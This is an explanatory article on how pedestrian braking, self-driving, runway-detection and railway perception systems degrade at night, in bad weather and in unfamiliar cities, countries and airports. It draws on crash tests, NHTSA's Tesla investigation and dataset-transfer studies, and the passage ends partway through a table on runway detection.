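Darkness has been the main weakness of automatic braking for pedestrians. In an IIHS study, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) cite earlier findings that this braking reduces police-reported pedestrian crashes by day but not at night. They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing a dark road. The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%.

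With low beams, no street lighting and the mannequin in black, the Honda did not slow down and the Mazda slowed by 30%. With high beams, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68%, which still means impacts at 24 km/h and 13 km/h. Street lighting of 10 or 20 lux helped with only some combinations of car and clothing.

Reflective clothing gave the most worrying result. Kidd and Spivey put reflective strips on the black clothing in a pattern that helps drivers recognise human movement, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down. This is probably because headlights turn the strips into bright lines separated by black gaps, a pattern that few pedestrians in a training set would show. Clothing that makes road workers conspicuous to people may therefore be an unfamiliar input to a detector. Kidd and Spivey suggest that either the hardware is inadequate or the algorithms cope badly with variations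 in how pedestrians look at night. The Forester, which uses a pair of cameras, stopped in all but one trial, so darkness alone did not make the task impossible at this speed.

Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians has improved since the first night tests. *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025), from the American motoring association AAA, reports that the systems tested avoided 60% of night collisions, compared with none in 2019. The two figures are reasonably comparable because the new procedure mirrored the old one, according to AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025). High-visibility clothing still sometimes interfered with detection at night. Carmakers have an incentive to improve these systems because IIHS requires a good rating in its pedestrian test for its highest 2026 safety award.

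Radar can help in the dark but does not guarantee a good result. In the older tests described in IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes*, the radar-only Volkswagen Taos performed essentially the same at night as during the day, while systems with cameras generally did worse at night. Among cars that combined cameras with radar, the benefit of radar varied.

### The investigation of Tesla's cameras

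Tesla instead began removing radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, and added software meant to detect when their view is degraded. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether this software works in Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In March 2026 the investigation became an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the scope as about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more recent incidents still to analyse.

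In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or it alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Both the vehicle detector and the software that should have recognised the poor visibility and warned the driver in time had failed.

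Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said that gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The nine crashes are therefore not enough to calculate a crash rate for poor visibility, which would also require the distance that FSD drove in fog, dust and glare.

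In April 2025, Tesla announced that "direct photon-counting" eliminates degradation from glare, according to NHTSA's summary of the investigation's first stage. The term suggests that the network uses raw sensor readings instead of processed images. Raw readings could preserve detail that an image signal processor would discard, but they cannot recover detail from pixels that the sun has saturated or restore light that fog has scattered.

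NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asks Tesla for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then alert the driver, and requests background on an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The request defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. This definition may exclude ordinary rain and darkness, which wipers and headlights can handle, so the investigation may cover only part of the problem with weather and light.

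NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The analysis was still under way in August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those about individual crashes and the radar document, but the answers on detection distances were still due on 12 August.

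### Waymo's preparation for snow

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares for winter. The company says its vehicles already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. It treats snow as a range of conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout, and from slush and tyre tracks to ice. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and reduces speed when the tyres lose grip.

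By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. It also tests on closed courses, where it can deliberately make vehicles lose grip on ice, and runs simulations year-round. Once it has validated the system, it sets rules for when its vehicles may operate in each location.

The steps are sensible, but the account gives no detection rates for snow. The miles in snow are also few compared with the more than 100 million driverless miles Waymo cites for its whole system. Even 100,000 miles would be about 0.1 per cent of that total, and they would have to cover all the conditions on Waymo's list.

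### Runways and railway tracks

A vision-based landing system has to find the runway from several kilometres away, so even thin haze matters. With a visibility of 5 km, a runway 3 km away keeps about 17% of its contrast. At night the painted markings and surface edges largely disappear, and the runway appears as a pattern of lights that a model trained only on daytime approaches has not learned.

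Snow can cause errors in distance even when the model finds the runway. A system that knows the runway's true width can calculate the distance from its width in the image:

distance = focal length × true width / width in the image

Suppose ploughs have cleared snow from only the central 30 m of a 45 m wide runway. If the software mistakes the dark strip for the whole runway, it calculates a distance of 3 km when the aircraft is 2 km away. The image can still be sharp and high-contrast, so an image-quality check would not catch the error.

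In summer, rails typically appear as two bright lines on darker ballast. After fresh snow they may disappear, and once a train has passed they can show as dark lines on white. In autumn, leaves cover the sleepers and sometimes the rails, and passing wheels crush them into a slippery film. If this film halves the braking rate from 0.8 to 0.4 m/s², the stopping distance from 120 km/h grows from about 690 m to 1,390 m. The perception system then has to detect obstacles at twice the distance, on track that looks different from its summer training images.

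Tunnel exits are difficult for cameras because daylight can be thousands of times brighter than the tunnel. At a distance of 690 m, a tunnel mouth 8 m wide is only 23 pixels wide in the image from a lens with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. An automatic exposure control that averages over the whole image would adjust to the dark walls and saturate this small patch, hiding anything on the track outside. A camera that combines short and long exposures can keep detail in both the tunnel and the daylight, but engineers have to test it at the distance where braking must begin, because by the time the train reaches the exit and the exposure has adapted, it is too late to stop.

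### What a year of recordings covers

Engineers can separate the effect of season from that of place by driving the same route repeatedly. Burnett, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Boreas*, did this in Toronto from November 2020 to November 2021, using a camera, a 128-beam lidar and a rotating radar. The dataset contains 44 drives totalling over 350 km, most of them on the same route, and includes night, rain and falling snow. Snowflakes fill the lidar data with false points but hardly change the radar data.

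The researchers labelled objects in three dimensions only in recordings from sunny weather, with 326,180 boxes in 7,111 lidar frames. The dataset can be used to test how well a vehicle locates itself in snow, but not to measure how many pedestrians a detector misses there. In a comparison by Burnett and colleagues, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset include night and rain but not snow, while the Canadian CADC dataset includes snow but neither night nor rain. None of the datasets built for object detection covered all seasons.

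Even a year of driving one route does not completely isolate the effect of season. Partway through the Boreas recordings, a firmware upgrade extended the radar's range from 200 to 250 m and made its distance steps finer, so a difference between an early drive and a late one may come from the firmware. *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) adds 643 km of data on more varied roads, including long tunnels and forest roads, and shows where current algorithms fail. It repeats each route about six times on average, but the weather varies only in some cases.

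Regular seasonal changes are easy to predict. Astronomical tables give the sun's height for every hour, and people know roughly when the leaves fall. A developer who records only from May to September still misses many of these changes. In Toronto, the data would contain no snow and few bare trees, and the midday sun would never be lower than about 44 degrees, although it reaches only 23 degrees in late December. Because weather lasts for hours, the number of separate days recorded matters more than the distance driven. If dense fog occurs on 10 days a year, 44 drives on randomly chosen days have a 29% chance of missing it.

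Extreme weather is harder to plan for because it does not occur in a typical year. In 2025, Waymo described the previous winter's snow in New Orleans as a once-in-100-year event. Five years of recording in one city would have about a 5% chance of including an event that rare. A fleet in 14 cities with independent weather would have a 13% chance each year of encountering one, and a higher chance if floods and dust storms are counted too. These odds are based on past weather, and a changing climate makes them less reliable.

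An operator can suspend service when a blizzard is forecast, even without knowing how its detectors would perform in one. A fog bank beyond the next hill or a patch of blowing dust may not be forecast, so the vehicle has to detect it with its own sensors.

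## New cities and countries for road vehicles

When an operator moves a car to another city, the sensors and software can stay the same while the vehicles, signs, rules and people around the car change. Some of these changes affect only how things look, but those that affect what the same image means are harder to notice.

| What changes | Example | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle types | Rickshaws and many more motorcycles in parts of Asia | Label shift |
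| Vehicle sizes | Large pickups in the United States, compact cars in Europe | Covariate shift, with some concept shift |
| Sign designs | Warning signs are yellow diamonds in the United States and red-edged triangles in most of Europe | Covariate shift |
| Sign meanings | "50" means miles per hour in Britain and kilometres per hour in France | Concept shift |
| Road markings | A yellow line separates opposing traffic in the United States and marks temporary lanes in Germany | Concept shift |
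| Driving side | Right in Boston, left in Singapore | Concept shift, with some covariate shift |
| Pedestrian behaviour | More people crossing between moving cars | Covariate shift for detection, concept shift for prediction |
| Animals | Kangaroos in Australia | Label shift, with a new class |
| Road layout | Roundabouts, narrow streets, tram tracks | Covariate shift |

In a city where people cross the road anywhere, a pedestrian detector has to find more people in front of the car, often partly hidden behind one another. Differences between cities are a bigger problem for software that predicts what pedestrians will do next, because a person who stands at the kerb and looks at the car usually waits in one city but crosses in another.

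Animals can cause errors even when the system detects them. Volvo reported in 2017 that its animal detection system, developed in Sweden, misjudged the distance of kangaroos in mid-hop. If software estimates distance from where an object appears to touch the road, and the camera is 1.4 m above the road, a kangaroo 20 m away with its feet half a metre off the ground would appear to be 31 m away.

### Car sizes in Germany and America

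For years, most research on 3D object detection relied on KITTI, a dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear daytime weather. Once several companies had released similar datasets from other places, researchers could test whether detectors trained in Germany worked elsewhere. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) converted five datasets to one format, trained lidar detectors on each and tested them on the others.

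A detection counted as correct only if the predicted 3D box and the true box overlapped by at least 70%. For cars within 70 m that were not heavily hidden, a detector called PointRCNN had an average precision of 68.9 when trained and tested on KITTI. The KITTI-trained detector scored 12.3 on Waymo's American recordings, while one trained on those recordings scored 67.9.

Wang and colleagues tested detectors from all five datasets on KITTI and found that those trained elsewhere detected the cars but drew the boxes badly. When the required overlap between predicted and true boxes was lowered below about 40%, these detectors did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. The researchers then gave each car the German detector had found in the American Waymo data its true size, without changing its position or direction, and the score rose from 12.3 to 63.0.

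The difference in average car size between KITTI and Waymo's data is just large enough to make a perfectly placed box fail the 70% overlap test. *Semi-Supervised Diversity-Aware Domain Adaptation for 3D Object detection* (Winter, Wawrzyński and colleagues, 2025) gives the average car box as 4.40 × 1.79 × 1.49 m in KITTI and 5.15 × 1.93 × 1.71 m in Waymo's data. An average KITTI box placed inside an average Waymo box fills 69% of its volume, so it narrowly fails. Seen from above, it fills 79% of the area and passes. The German detector scored 43.9 on this easier test, much better than on the volume test.

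Lidar records only the surfaces that face it, so a detector can't measure a car's length from directly behind. It instead predicts a length that was typical in training. The same points on a rear bumper may come from a 4.3 m Volkswagen Golf in Karlsruhe or a 5.9 m Ford pickup in Phoenix, which is why the table lists some concept shift for vehicle sizes.

Wang and colleagues tried three corrections. The simplest added the average size difference to every predicted box. The second, statistical normalization, resized each labelled car in the original training data by that difference, scaled the lidar points inside it to match, and fine-tuned the detector on the altered scenes. This method needs average car sizes from the new country, which an operator could get from sales or registration records, but no labelled recordings from there. The third fine-tuned the detector on ten labelled scenes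 from the new place.

| Method | Germany to America | America to Germany |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| Size difference added to the output | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Statistical normalization | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Ten labelled local scenes | 55.3 | 51.8 |
| True sizes given for detected cars | 63.0 | 60.6 |
| Detector trained locally | 67.9 | 68.9 |

Statistical normalization recovered two-thirds of the loss in one direction and about 60% in the other. Adding the difference to the output failed because the detectors had already partly adjusted their boxes to fit the cars they detected, so the full correction overshot.

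For braking, the fall from 68.9 to 12.3 is less serious than it looks, because misplacing the ends of a car is far less dangerous than missing the car. If the detector places the near end correctly, an error of 0.75 m at the far end hardly matters. If it places the centre correctly, the rear bumper of the car ahead appears almost 0.4 m too far away, which matters in a slow queue but much less on a motorway.

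### Why two datasets differ in more than place

The KITTI and Waymo datasets were recorded in different countries, with different lidars and in different conditions. KITTI used one 64-beam lidar and contains only clear days, while Waymo combined five lidars and also recorded in rain and at night. A drop in score from one dataset to the other could come from any of these differences, so Embacher and colleagues compared camera layouts in simulation.

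The datasets also follow different labelling rules. According to Winter and colleagues, Waymo's boxes include a car's side mirrors, but KITTI's and nuScenes' do not. Waymo also puts all motor vehicles into one class, whereas KITTI separates cars, vans and trucks. Part of the extra size of the average "American car" may therefore come from these rules. A carmaker that labels all its recordings by the same rules would avoid this part of the loss.

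In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors* (2024), Eskandar tested nine detectors on six pairs of datasets to try to separate the effects of place, sensor and weather. Many of these detectors start from anchors, template boxes of a fixed size, and calculate how each object differs from the template. Eskandar trained a detector called SECOND on Waymo's data, then raised its score for cars on KITTI from 16.4 to 66.8 by changing only the size of its anchors, without retraining.

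The same adjustment raised its score on nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, only from 18.7 to 21.3. The average boxes in the Waymo and nuScenes data are close in size and overlap by 88% when centred on each other, so the size difference alone should not make a detection fail. The lidar is a more likely cause of the low score, because the nuScenes unit has only 32 beams and spreads them over a taller field of view.

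Eskandar chose the anchor sizes by testing them on labelled KITTI data, so an operator without local labels should expect less than 66.8. The best anchors were always smaller than the original ones, even when the local cars were larger, so the adjustment evidently corrects something besides car size.

To isolate the effect of the lidar, Eskandar thinned KITTI's scans from 64 beams to 16, keeping place, weather and labels the same. Tested on the thinned scans, a detector trained on the full ones scored 54.1 for cars, compared with 72.7 for one trained on thinned scans. The weather test changed the town as well as the weather, because its rainy recordings came from Kirkland, near Seattle. Detectors trained on Waymo's clear-weather data did at least as well there as detectors trained on Kirkland data.

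Training on cars of many sizes is an alternative to correcting for each country. Eskandar tested this by randomly resizing the cars in the training data, which raised SECOND's score on KITTI from 16.4 to 41.9 but lowered its score on Waymo's own data from 57.4 to 49.0.

### How far a few local recordings go

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on a few labelled frames. They chose a varied set of frames by comparing the network's internal responses to the objects in each one.

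| Cars, detector trained on Waymo's data | Tested on KITTI | Tested on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.2 | 19.2 |
| Statistical normalization | 63.6 | 22.3 |
| 10 local frames | 79.2 | 29.6 |
| 100 local frames | 82.2 | 32.1 |
| Detector trained locally | 84.7 | 35.5 |

Labelling ten frames, which takes a few minutes, closed 90% of the gap on KITTI and 64% on nuScenes, where the lidar differs more. However, these scores cover only cars. Ten frames of city traffic can easily show a hundred cars, enough to learn their usual size, but are unlikely to show a rickshaw, a kangaroo or a child on a scooter.

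Adapting to several places at once worked less well. Winter and colleagues fine-tuned a Waymo-trained detector on ten frames from each of the three datasets together. It reached 81.2 on KITTI, but its score on Waymo data fell from 67.2 to 35.3. They conclude that a company should adapt separately for each region. The drop may come mostly from fine-tuning on only 30 frames, since Tanaka and colleagues got good results by training one detector on complete recordings from two vehicles. A maker that keeps a separate model for each region needs separate approval evidence for each model.

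### From Boston to Singapore with the same sensors

The nuScenes dataset allows a cleaner comparison because the cars that recorded Boston and Singapore had the same sensor layout. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a test of SparseDrive, a network that plans a path directly from camera images. When the network was trained only on Boston data, its planned path differed from the human driver's by an average of 0.61 m in Boston and by 1.06 to 1.32 m in three districts of Singapore. The share of planned paths that would have caused a collision rose from 0.01% in Boston to between 0.10% and 0.51% in the Singapore districts.

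A network moved to Singapore might do worse because the city is unfamiliar, or because its roads are harder to predict even for a locally trained network. *RoCA* (2025) helps separate these causes by reporting results before and after local training. In scenes where the car had to turn, a small version of SparseDrive moved from Boston to Singapore had an error of 1.06 m, which fell to 0.79 m after fine-tuning on Singapore data. In the opposite direction, fine-tuning reduced the error from 1.01 to 0.67 m. A good part of the loss in accuracy therefore comes from unfamiliarity with the place. Perception and planning are parts of one network here, so the test can't show whether it failed to detect something or planned badly around it, and the change in driving side could cause either.

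Another option is to let the network adjust itself on the road without labels. In the 2026 experiment, this reduced SparseDrive's error in the three Singapore districts by 0.07 to 0.16 m. The gain is modest, and the model in service would no longer be the frozen model the maker tested.

Driving models seem to describe scenes in a new country better than they choose how to drive there. In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea, and a group of other countries. Its scene descriptions scored 92 to 93 out of 100, almost the same as those of a model trained on all regions. It chose the correct driving behaviour in only about 12 to 13% of cases, compared with 29.5% for the model trained on all regions. The size of this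 drop is uncertain because even 29.5% is poor and software produced many of the labels. *CityGen* (2026), which uses separate parts of the nuScenes dataset as familiar and unfamiliar cities, reports significant losses in both perception and planning.

### Road signs

Governments drew up the Vienna Convention partly to make signs more uniform, but signs still typically differ between countries, as *Cross-domain Multi-step Thinking* (2024) notes. Some countries write "stop" in their own language, and China and the United States use different designs for "no overtaking".

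In *TSCLIP*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on signs from China and Slovenia and tested it on signs from elsewhere. They used 46 common kinds of sign from ten datasets. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on a worldwide collection of about a million images in 454 categories. For each test country, they excluded that country's images from training.

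| Country of the test signs | Trained on China and Slovenia | Trained worldwide, without the test country |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 74% | 95% |
| Germany | 60% | 95% |
| Iran | 68% | 91% |
| Russia | 57% | 93% |
| Turkey | 33% | 90% |
| United States | 21% | 91% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the categories and training images differ. But the network did far better on the second test, even with about ten times as many categories to confuse. Varied training data seem to solve most of the problem of unfamiliar sign designs, though the training data still included images from neighbouring countries with similar signs, which probably helped.

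A stronger model also helps. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from the internet, averaged 93.5% in the worldwide test, compared with 89.0% for ResNet50. But without training on signs, CLIP recognised only about 20% of them in the 2024 test.

These classifiers received images already cropped around the sign, so their scores don't measure how well a system finds signs in the street. At 91% accuracy, a classifier misreads about one image in eleven. A car sees each sign in many frames, but the classifier may well misread an unfamiliar design the same way in all of them.

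The scores also do not measure whether the software applies the right rule. If a classifier correctly reads "50" on a British sign but the next program assumes kilometres per hour, the car will use the wrong limit. Fixing this takes one line of code once someone knows it is needed, while an unfamiliar sign design requires new training data.

### Traffic lights

Traffic lights have fewer designs than signs, but their position and sequence vary. American lights usually hang on the far side of a junction, while German ones stand near the stop line, where a car waiting at the front may need a wide or upward-facing camera to see them. Many Japanese lights are horizontal. British and German lights show red and amber together before green, a combination that would be rare in American training data. Most American states let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, unless a sign forbids it.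 Germany allows the turn only where a special sign permits it, so this is a concept shift, in which the same red light calls for a different decision.

Even a short move between locations can cause a shift. The Bosch Small Traffic Lights Dataset, recorded in California, takes its training and test images from different locations. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street datasets, calls the resulting gap notable. The survey also describes labelling faults in traffic-light data, such as unlabelled lights and lights whose class changes between frames. A fair comparison of traffic lights between countries, like the one for signs, would need lights labelled by the same rules in each country.

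### How an operator enters a city

Robotaxi companies generally expand one city at a time, in roughly this order:

1. People drive the sensor-equipped cars through the streets, and engineers use the recordings to build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, stop lines, signs and traffic lights.
2. The software drives with a trained person behind the wheel. Engineers examine each time that person takes over and compare the results with those from established cities.
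3. Developers add difficult local scenes to the training data and to simulations, then test the revised software.
4. The cars drive without anyone behind the wheel in a limited area, often with employees as the first passengers.
5. The company admits the public and gradually adds streets, hours and faster roads.

Each stage exposes the software to more of the new place while limiting the harm an error can cause. The supervised stage works well for differences that appear every day, such as an unusual junction, but less well for a yearly street festival or the first snowfall, which may come after the supervising driver has left.

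Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would offer rides in Las Vegas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Waymo to offer driverless rides in four more US cities*). All four share a driving side, national sign standards and broadly similar vehicles with Waymo's older markets. The findings from Germany and Singapore therefore apply little to them, and weather and road layout should matter more, especially in Denver, where it snows.

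Moving to a new country is a bigger change than moving to a new city in the same country. Waymo's first foreign city was Tokyo, where human drivers began using its cars to map the streets in 2025. In October 2025, the company announced plans to offer driverless rides in London in 2026. Traffic drives on the left in both cities, and their streets, signs and typical cars differ from those in Phoenix.

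### Driving with and without a detailed map

A detailed map makes part of the perception task easier in a new city. If the map stores the position of every traffic light and the lane it controls, the detector only has to determine which lamp is lit. An engineer can also check the stored signs and speed limits before the first driverless trip. But the operator has to map each city in advance and update the map for roadworks and new rules. Sign recognition can help with that work. In a road test, Zhao, Qi and colleagues combined recognised signs, their positions and automatically generated descriptions of the rules into map annotations.

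A map can also help the planner adapt. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) started with software that had learned from recordings of people driving in Boston. They built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, and filled it with copies of the software that drove among one another. Each copy was rewarded for reaching its goal and penalized for colliding or leaving the road. A further penalty kept its driving close to what it had learned from the Boston recordings.

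The share of trips in Singapore that reached their goal rose from 42% to over 90%, although the software was not trained on any recordings of local drivers. Much of the difference between the two cities therefore seems to lie in information that a map contains. The experiment is good evidence about planning in a new city, but the simulator gave the software the positions of nearby vehicles and roads directly, bypassing cameras and lidar. It therefore did not test perception tasks such as detecting a rickshaw or reading a sign.

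Developers of map-free systems train one large network on driving from many places and expect it to interpret a new street from sensor data alone. The British company Wayve is the best-known example. If this works, the operator can skip the mapping stage, but the network has to infer every lane and rule that a map would have supplied. According to Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, Wayve has shown that large models can drive in new cities that resemble their training data, but still need recordings of local driving where traffic patterns are distinctly different. The operator therefore has to judge in advance whether a city is similar enough.

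### Results from new cities and old ones

Studies on public datasets report detection scores for familiar and unfamiliar places, but mostly for research models and recorded scenes. Companies have better evidence from their own fleets, but they publish it in a different form. Waymo, for example, publishes crash rates for cities it has served for some time, alongside estimates for human drivers. Crash rates depend on planning, braking and the behaviour of other drivers as well as perception, so they don't show whether a detector misses more pedestrians in a new city.

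Crash counts take a long time to show whether a fleet is less safe in a new city. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles in its old cities and drives 200,000 miles during its first months in a new one. If the crash rate stays the same, the fleet has an 82% chance of no injury crash in that period. If the rate doubles, the chance is still 67%. Detection errors are much more frequent than crashes, so an operator could find a difference sooner by comparing miss rates in the old and new cities, using random samples of recordings that people have labeled by the same rules.

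## New airports and new railway lines

Aircraft and trains go to fewer kinds of places than cars do. An aircraft usually lands on a runway whose position, length and width are in an official database, and a train follows rails that appear on a plan with every signal and switch. Their software can look up much of what a car has to work out from its sensors. This helps a great deal in finding mapped objects, such as runways, but much less in finding unmapped ones, such as a cow on the track.

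### How a landing system calculates its position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage landing system modelled on Daedalean's, which also has a fourth stage.

1. A neural network searches the whole camera image for runways and draws a box around each one.
2. The software cuts out the selected box and passes it to a second network, which locates the runway's corners or edges.
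3. Conventional geometric software calculates where the camera must be for the runway to look like that.
4. A filter combines the results from successive frames, so that one bad frame has little effect.

*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a pipeline that chooses between detected boxes by confidence alone, which works well unless two parallel runways are in view. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out that errors in the box also carry over to later stages. For example, a badly placed box can cut off a corner of the runway.

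Engineers call the third stage the Perspective-n-Point problem. The software knows the true coordinates of n points, here the four corners, and searches for the camera position and orientation that minimise this sum:

sum over the corners of (distance in pixels between the observed corner and the predicted corner)²

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) warns that at low altitude the solution becomes sensitive to small errors in the corners. One remedy is to give uncertain corners less weight, as *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) does.

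The runway's four corners in the image provide eight numbers, a row and a column for each corner, while position and orientation have only six unknowns. The two extra numbers allow a consistency check. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) also calculate bounds on the position error that hold with a stated probability even if a fault goes undetected.

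Distance comes mainly from how wide the runway looks, and height from how strongly its two sides converge. For a camera above the extended centreline:

tan(lean of each side from vertical in the image) = half the runway's width / height

From a height of 105 m, the sides of a 46 m wide runway appear to lean by about 12 degrees in the image. An error of 1 degree in that angle changes the calculated height by 8 to 10 m. At long range, image resolution limits accuracy. In the LARD images, which are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, a 45 m wide runway 6 km away is less than 7 pixels wide. An error of one pixel in that width changes the calculated distance by roughly 15%, or 900 m.

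### What differs between airports

| Feature | How it varies | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 19 to 46 m among a few airports in Florida | Wrong distance and height |
| Slope | Level, or rising or falling by a few per cent | Wrong height and approach angle |
| Markings | Broad stripes at the start of large runways, often only a number and centreline on small ones | Missed runway or misplaced corner |
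| Surface | Dark asphalt, pale concrete, grass | Little contrast with the ground |
| Terrain | Water, desert, forest, city | Unfamiliar background, corners hidden by trees |
| Approach path | 3 degrees at most airports, 5.5 at London City | Unfamiliar viewing angle |
| Lighting | Different patterns of approach and edge lights | Missed runway at night |
| Neighbours | Parallel runways, taxiways and roads | Guidance to the wrong surface |

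A wrong runway width leads to a wrong distance estimate, as with the partly ploughed runway described earlier. Suppose a system assumes a width of 46 m, the width of the runway Daedalean used at Melbourne, Florida. The aircraft is on a standard 3-degree approach, 1,000 m from the start of the runway and 52 m up. The table uses the widths of other runways on the list for Daedalean's flight tests.

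| True width | Calculated distance | Calculated height |
|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 1,000 m | 52 m |
| 32 m | 1,440 m | 75 m |
| 23 m | 2,000 m | 105 m |
| 19 m | 2,420 m | 127 m |

The calculated approach angle is 3 degrees in every row because distance and height grow by the same factor, so a display of that angle would look normal. But an autopilot that raised the nose for touchdown at a calculated height of 10 m would do so at an actual height of only 5 m over the 23 m runway.

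This is concept shift, since the right distance for the same image depends on the airport. Daedalean's system resolves the ambiguity by looking up the runway's width. A system that also uses the runway's length has some protection against a wrong entry, because a rectangle with the wrong proportions doesn't fit the image from any position.

Slope has a similar effect on the angle. If a runway rises by 2% away from the aircraft, a 3-degree approach looks like one of about 4.1 degrees. Software that assumed the runway was level would calculate a height of 145 m at 2 km, when the aircraft is actually at 105 m, and would guide it too low. Daedalean therefore stores the slope as well.

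The accuracy of these corrections is limited by the accuracy of the database. Bougacha and colleagues checked an open database of runway corners and found that the positions were typically off by a few metres, and sometimes by more where crews had repainted the markings. A 3 m error in a 45 m runway width changes the calculated distance by about 7%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar runways in Florida

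*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) contains the most direct comparison of familiar and unfamiliar runways. It describes a year-long project by Daedalean and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Daedalean collected images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. People labelled over 200,000 of them, and a simulator generated another 30,000.

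The system's second network estimates six values that describe the runway's shape in the image. One is the distance in pixels between the runway's near end and the vanishing point, where the runway's sides would meet if extended. The system does not rely on the runway's corners, because trees can hide them and small errors in locating them cause large errors in height.

In an interim check during development, the median error in that distance was between 1.1 and 5.8 pixels on new approaches to runways the network had trained on. On runways left out of training, it was 17.3 pixels, which is large given that the images were 128 pixels wide and the runway filled only about a third of that width. The network also misplaced the vanishing point vertically by 16.8 pixels on these runways. The two errors are similar, so the network probably located the near end of the runway fairly well and erred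 mainly in where the sides would meet.

The failures were milder in flight tests in March 2021. A Cessna made four approaches to runway 12L at Vero Beach, an airport absent from the training data, and the system worked well on two. On the other two, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the correct one. Its estimated uncertainty was high, so it gave no guidance, which is safer than giving wrong guidance. The system worked on all three approaches to the wider runway 12R, despite severe glare. On those approaches it slightly underestimated distance and height because the runway width in the database was slightly wrong, but its estimate of the approach angle was accurate to within 0.3 degrees, as expected from the arithmetic above.

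Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges that resembled the ends of a runway. A test set of only landing approaches would not contain such a scene.

### Hundreds of airports, mostly simulated

Fourteen airports are too few to represent the world's runways, and flying to hundreds is expensive, so researchers have turned to synthetic images. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) introduced an open dataset of mostly synthetic images, with some hand-labelled footage of real landings. The dataset covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle about 80% of commercial traffic.

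Bougacha and colleagues started the second version from the 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 that had good enough satellite images. They rendered landing approaches with three virtual globes, such as Google Earth, and two flight simulators, which produced about 110,000 images. They reserved about half of the airports for testing.

A YOLOv8 detector scored 96.7 out of 100 on these unfamiliar airports when its box had to overlap the true one by at least half. Unfamiliarity can therefore have lowered this score by at most 3.3 points. Averaged over stricter overlap requirements, the score was 69.7, so many boxes fitted loosely. The loose fit may not matter much, because Daedalean's system enlarges each box threefold before the second stage.

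Runways were harder to detect on approaches outside the dataset's standard limits. Those limits allow approach angles of up to 5.2 degrees, which would exclude London City's steeper approach. A detector trained only on views within the limits found 4,632 of 8,178 runways seen from slightly outside the limits on position or orientation. Adding such views to the training data raised the number found to 7,808.

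Changing the rendering software affected at least one detector more than changing the airport. The detector, trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator, did well on X-Plane images of unfamiliar airports but poorly on images from the other four programs, evidently because it had learned how X-Plane draws runways. Real camera images differ from those of all five programs, so the score of 96.7 is good evidence of performance on new airports in simulation but much weaker evidence of performance on real ones. The dataset also excludes bad weather, runways without the broad stripes, and airports with poor satellite images.

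In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested runway detection on real photographs. They had images from 27 US airports and kept eight of the airports out of all training. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision on 200 daytime images from those eight, averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

| Training images | Airports in training | Score |
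|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 19 | 58.6 |
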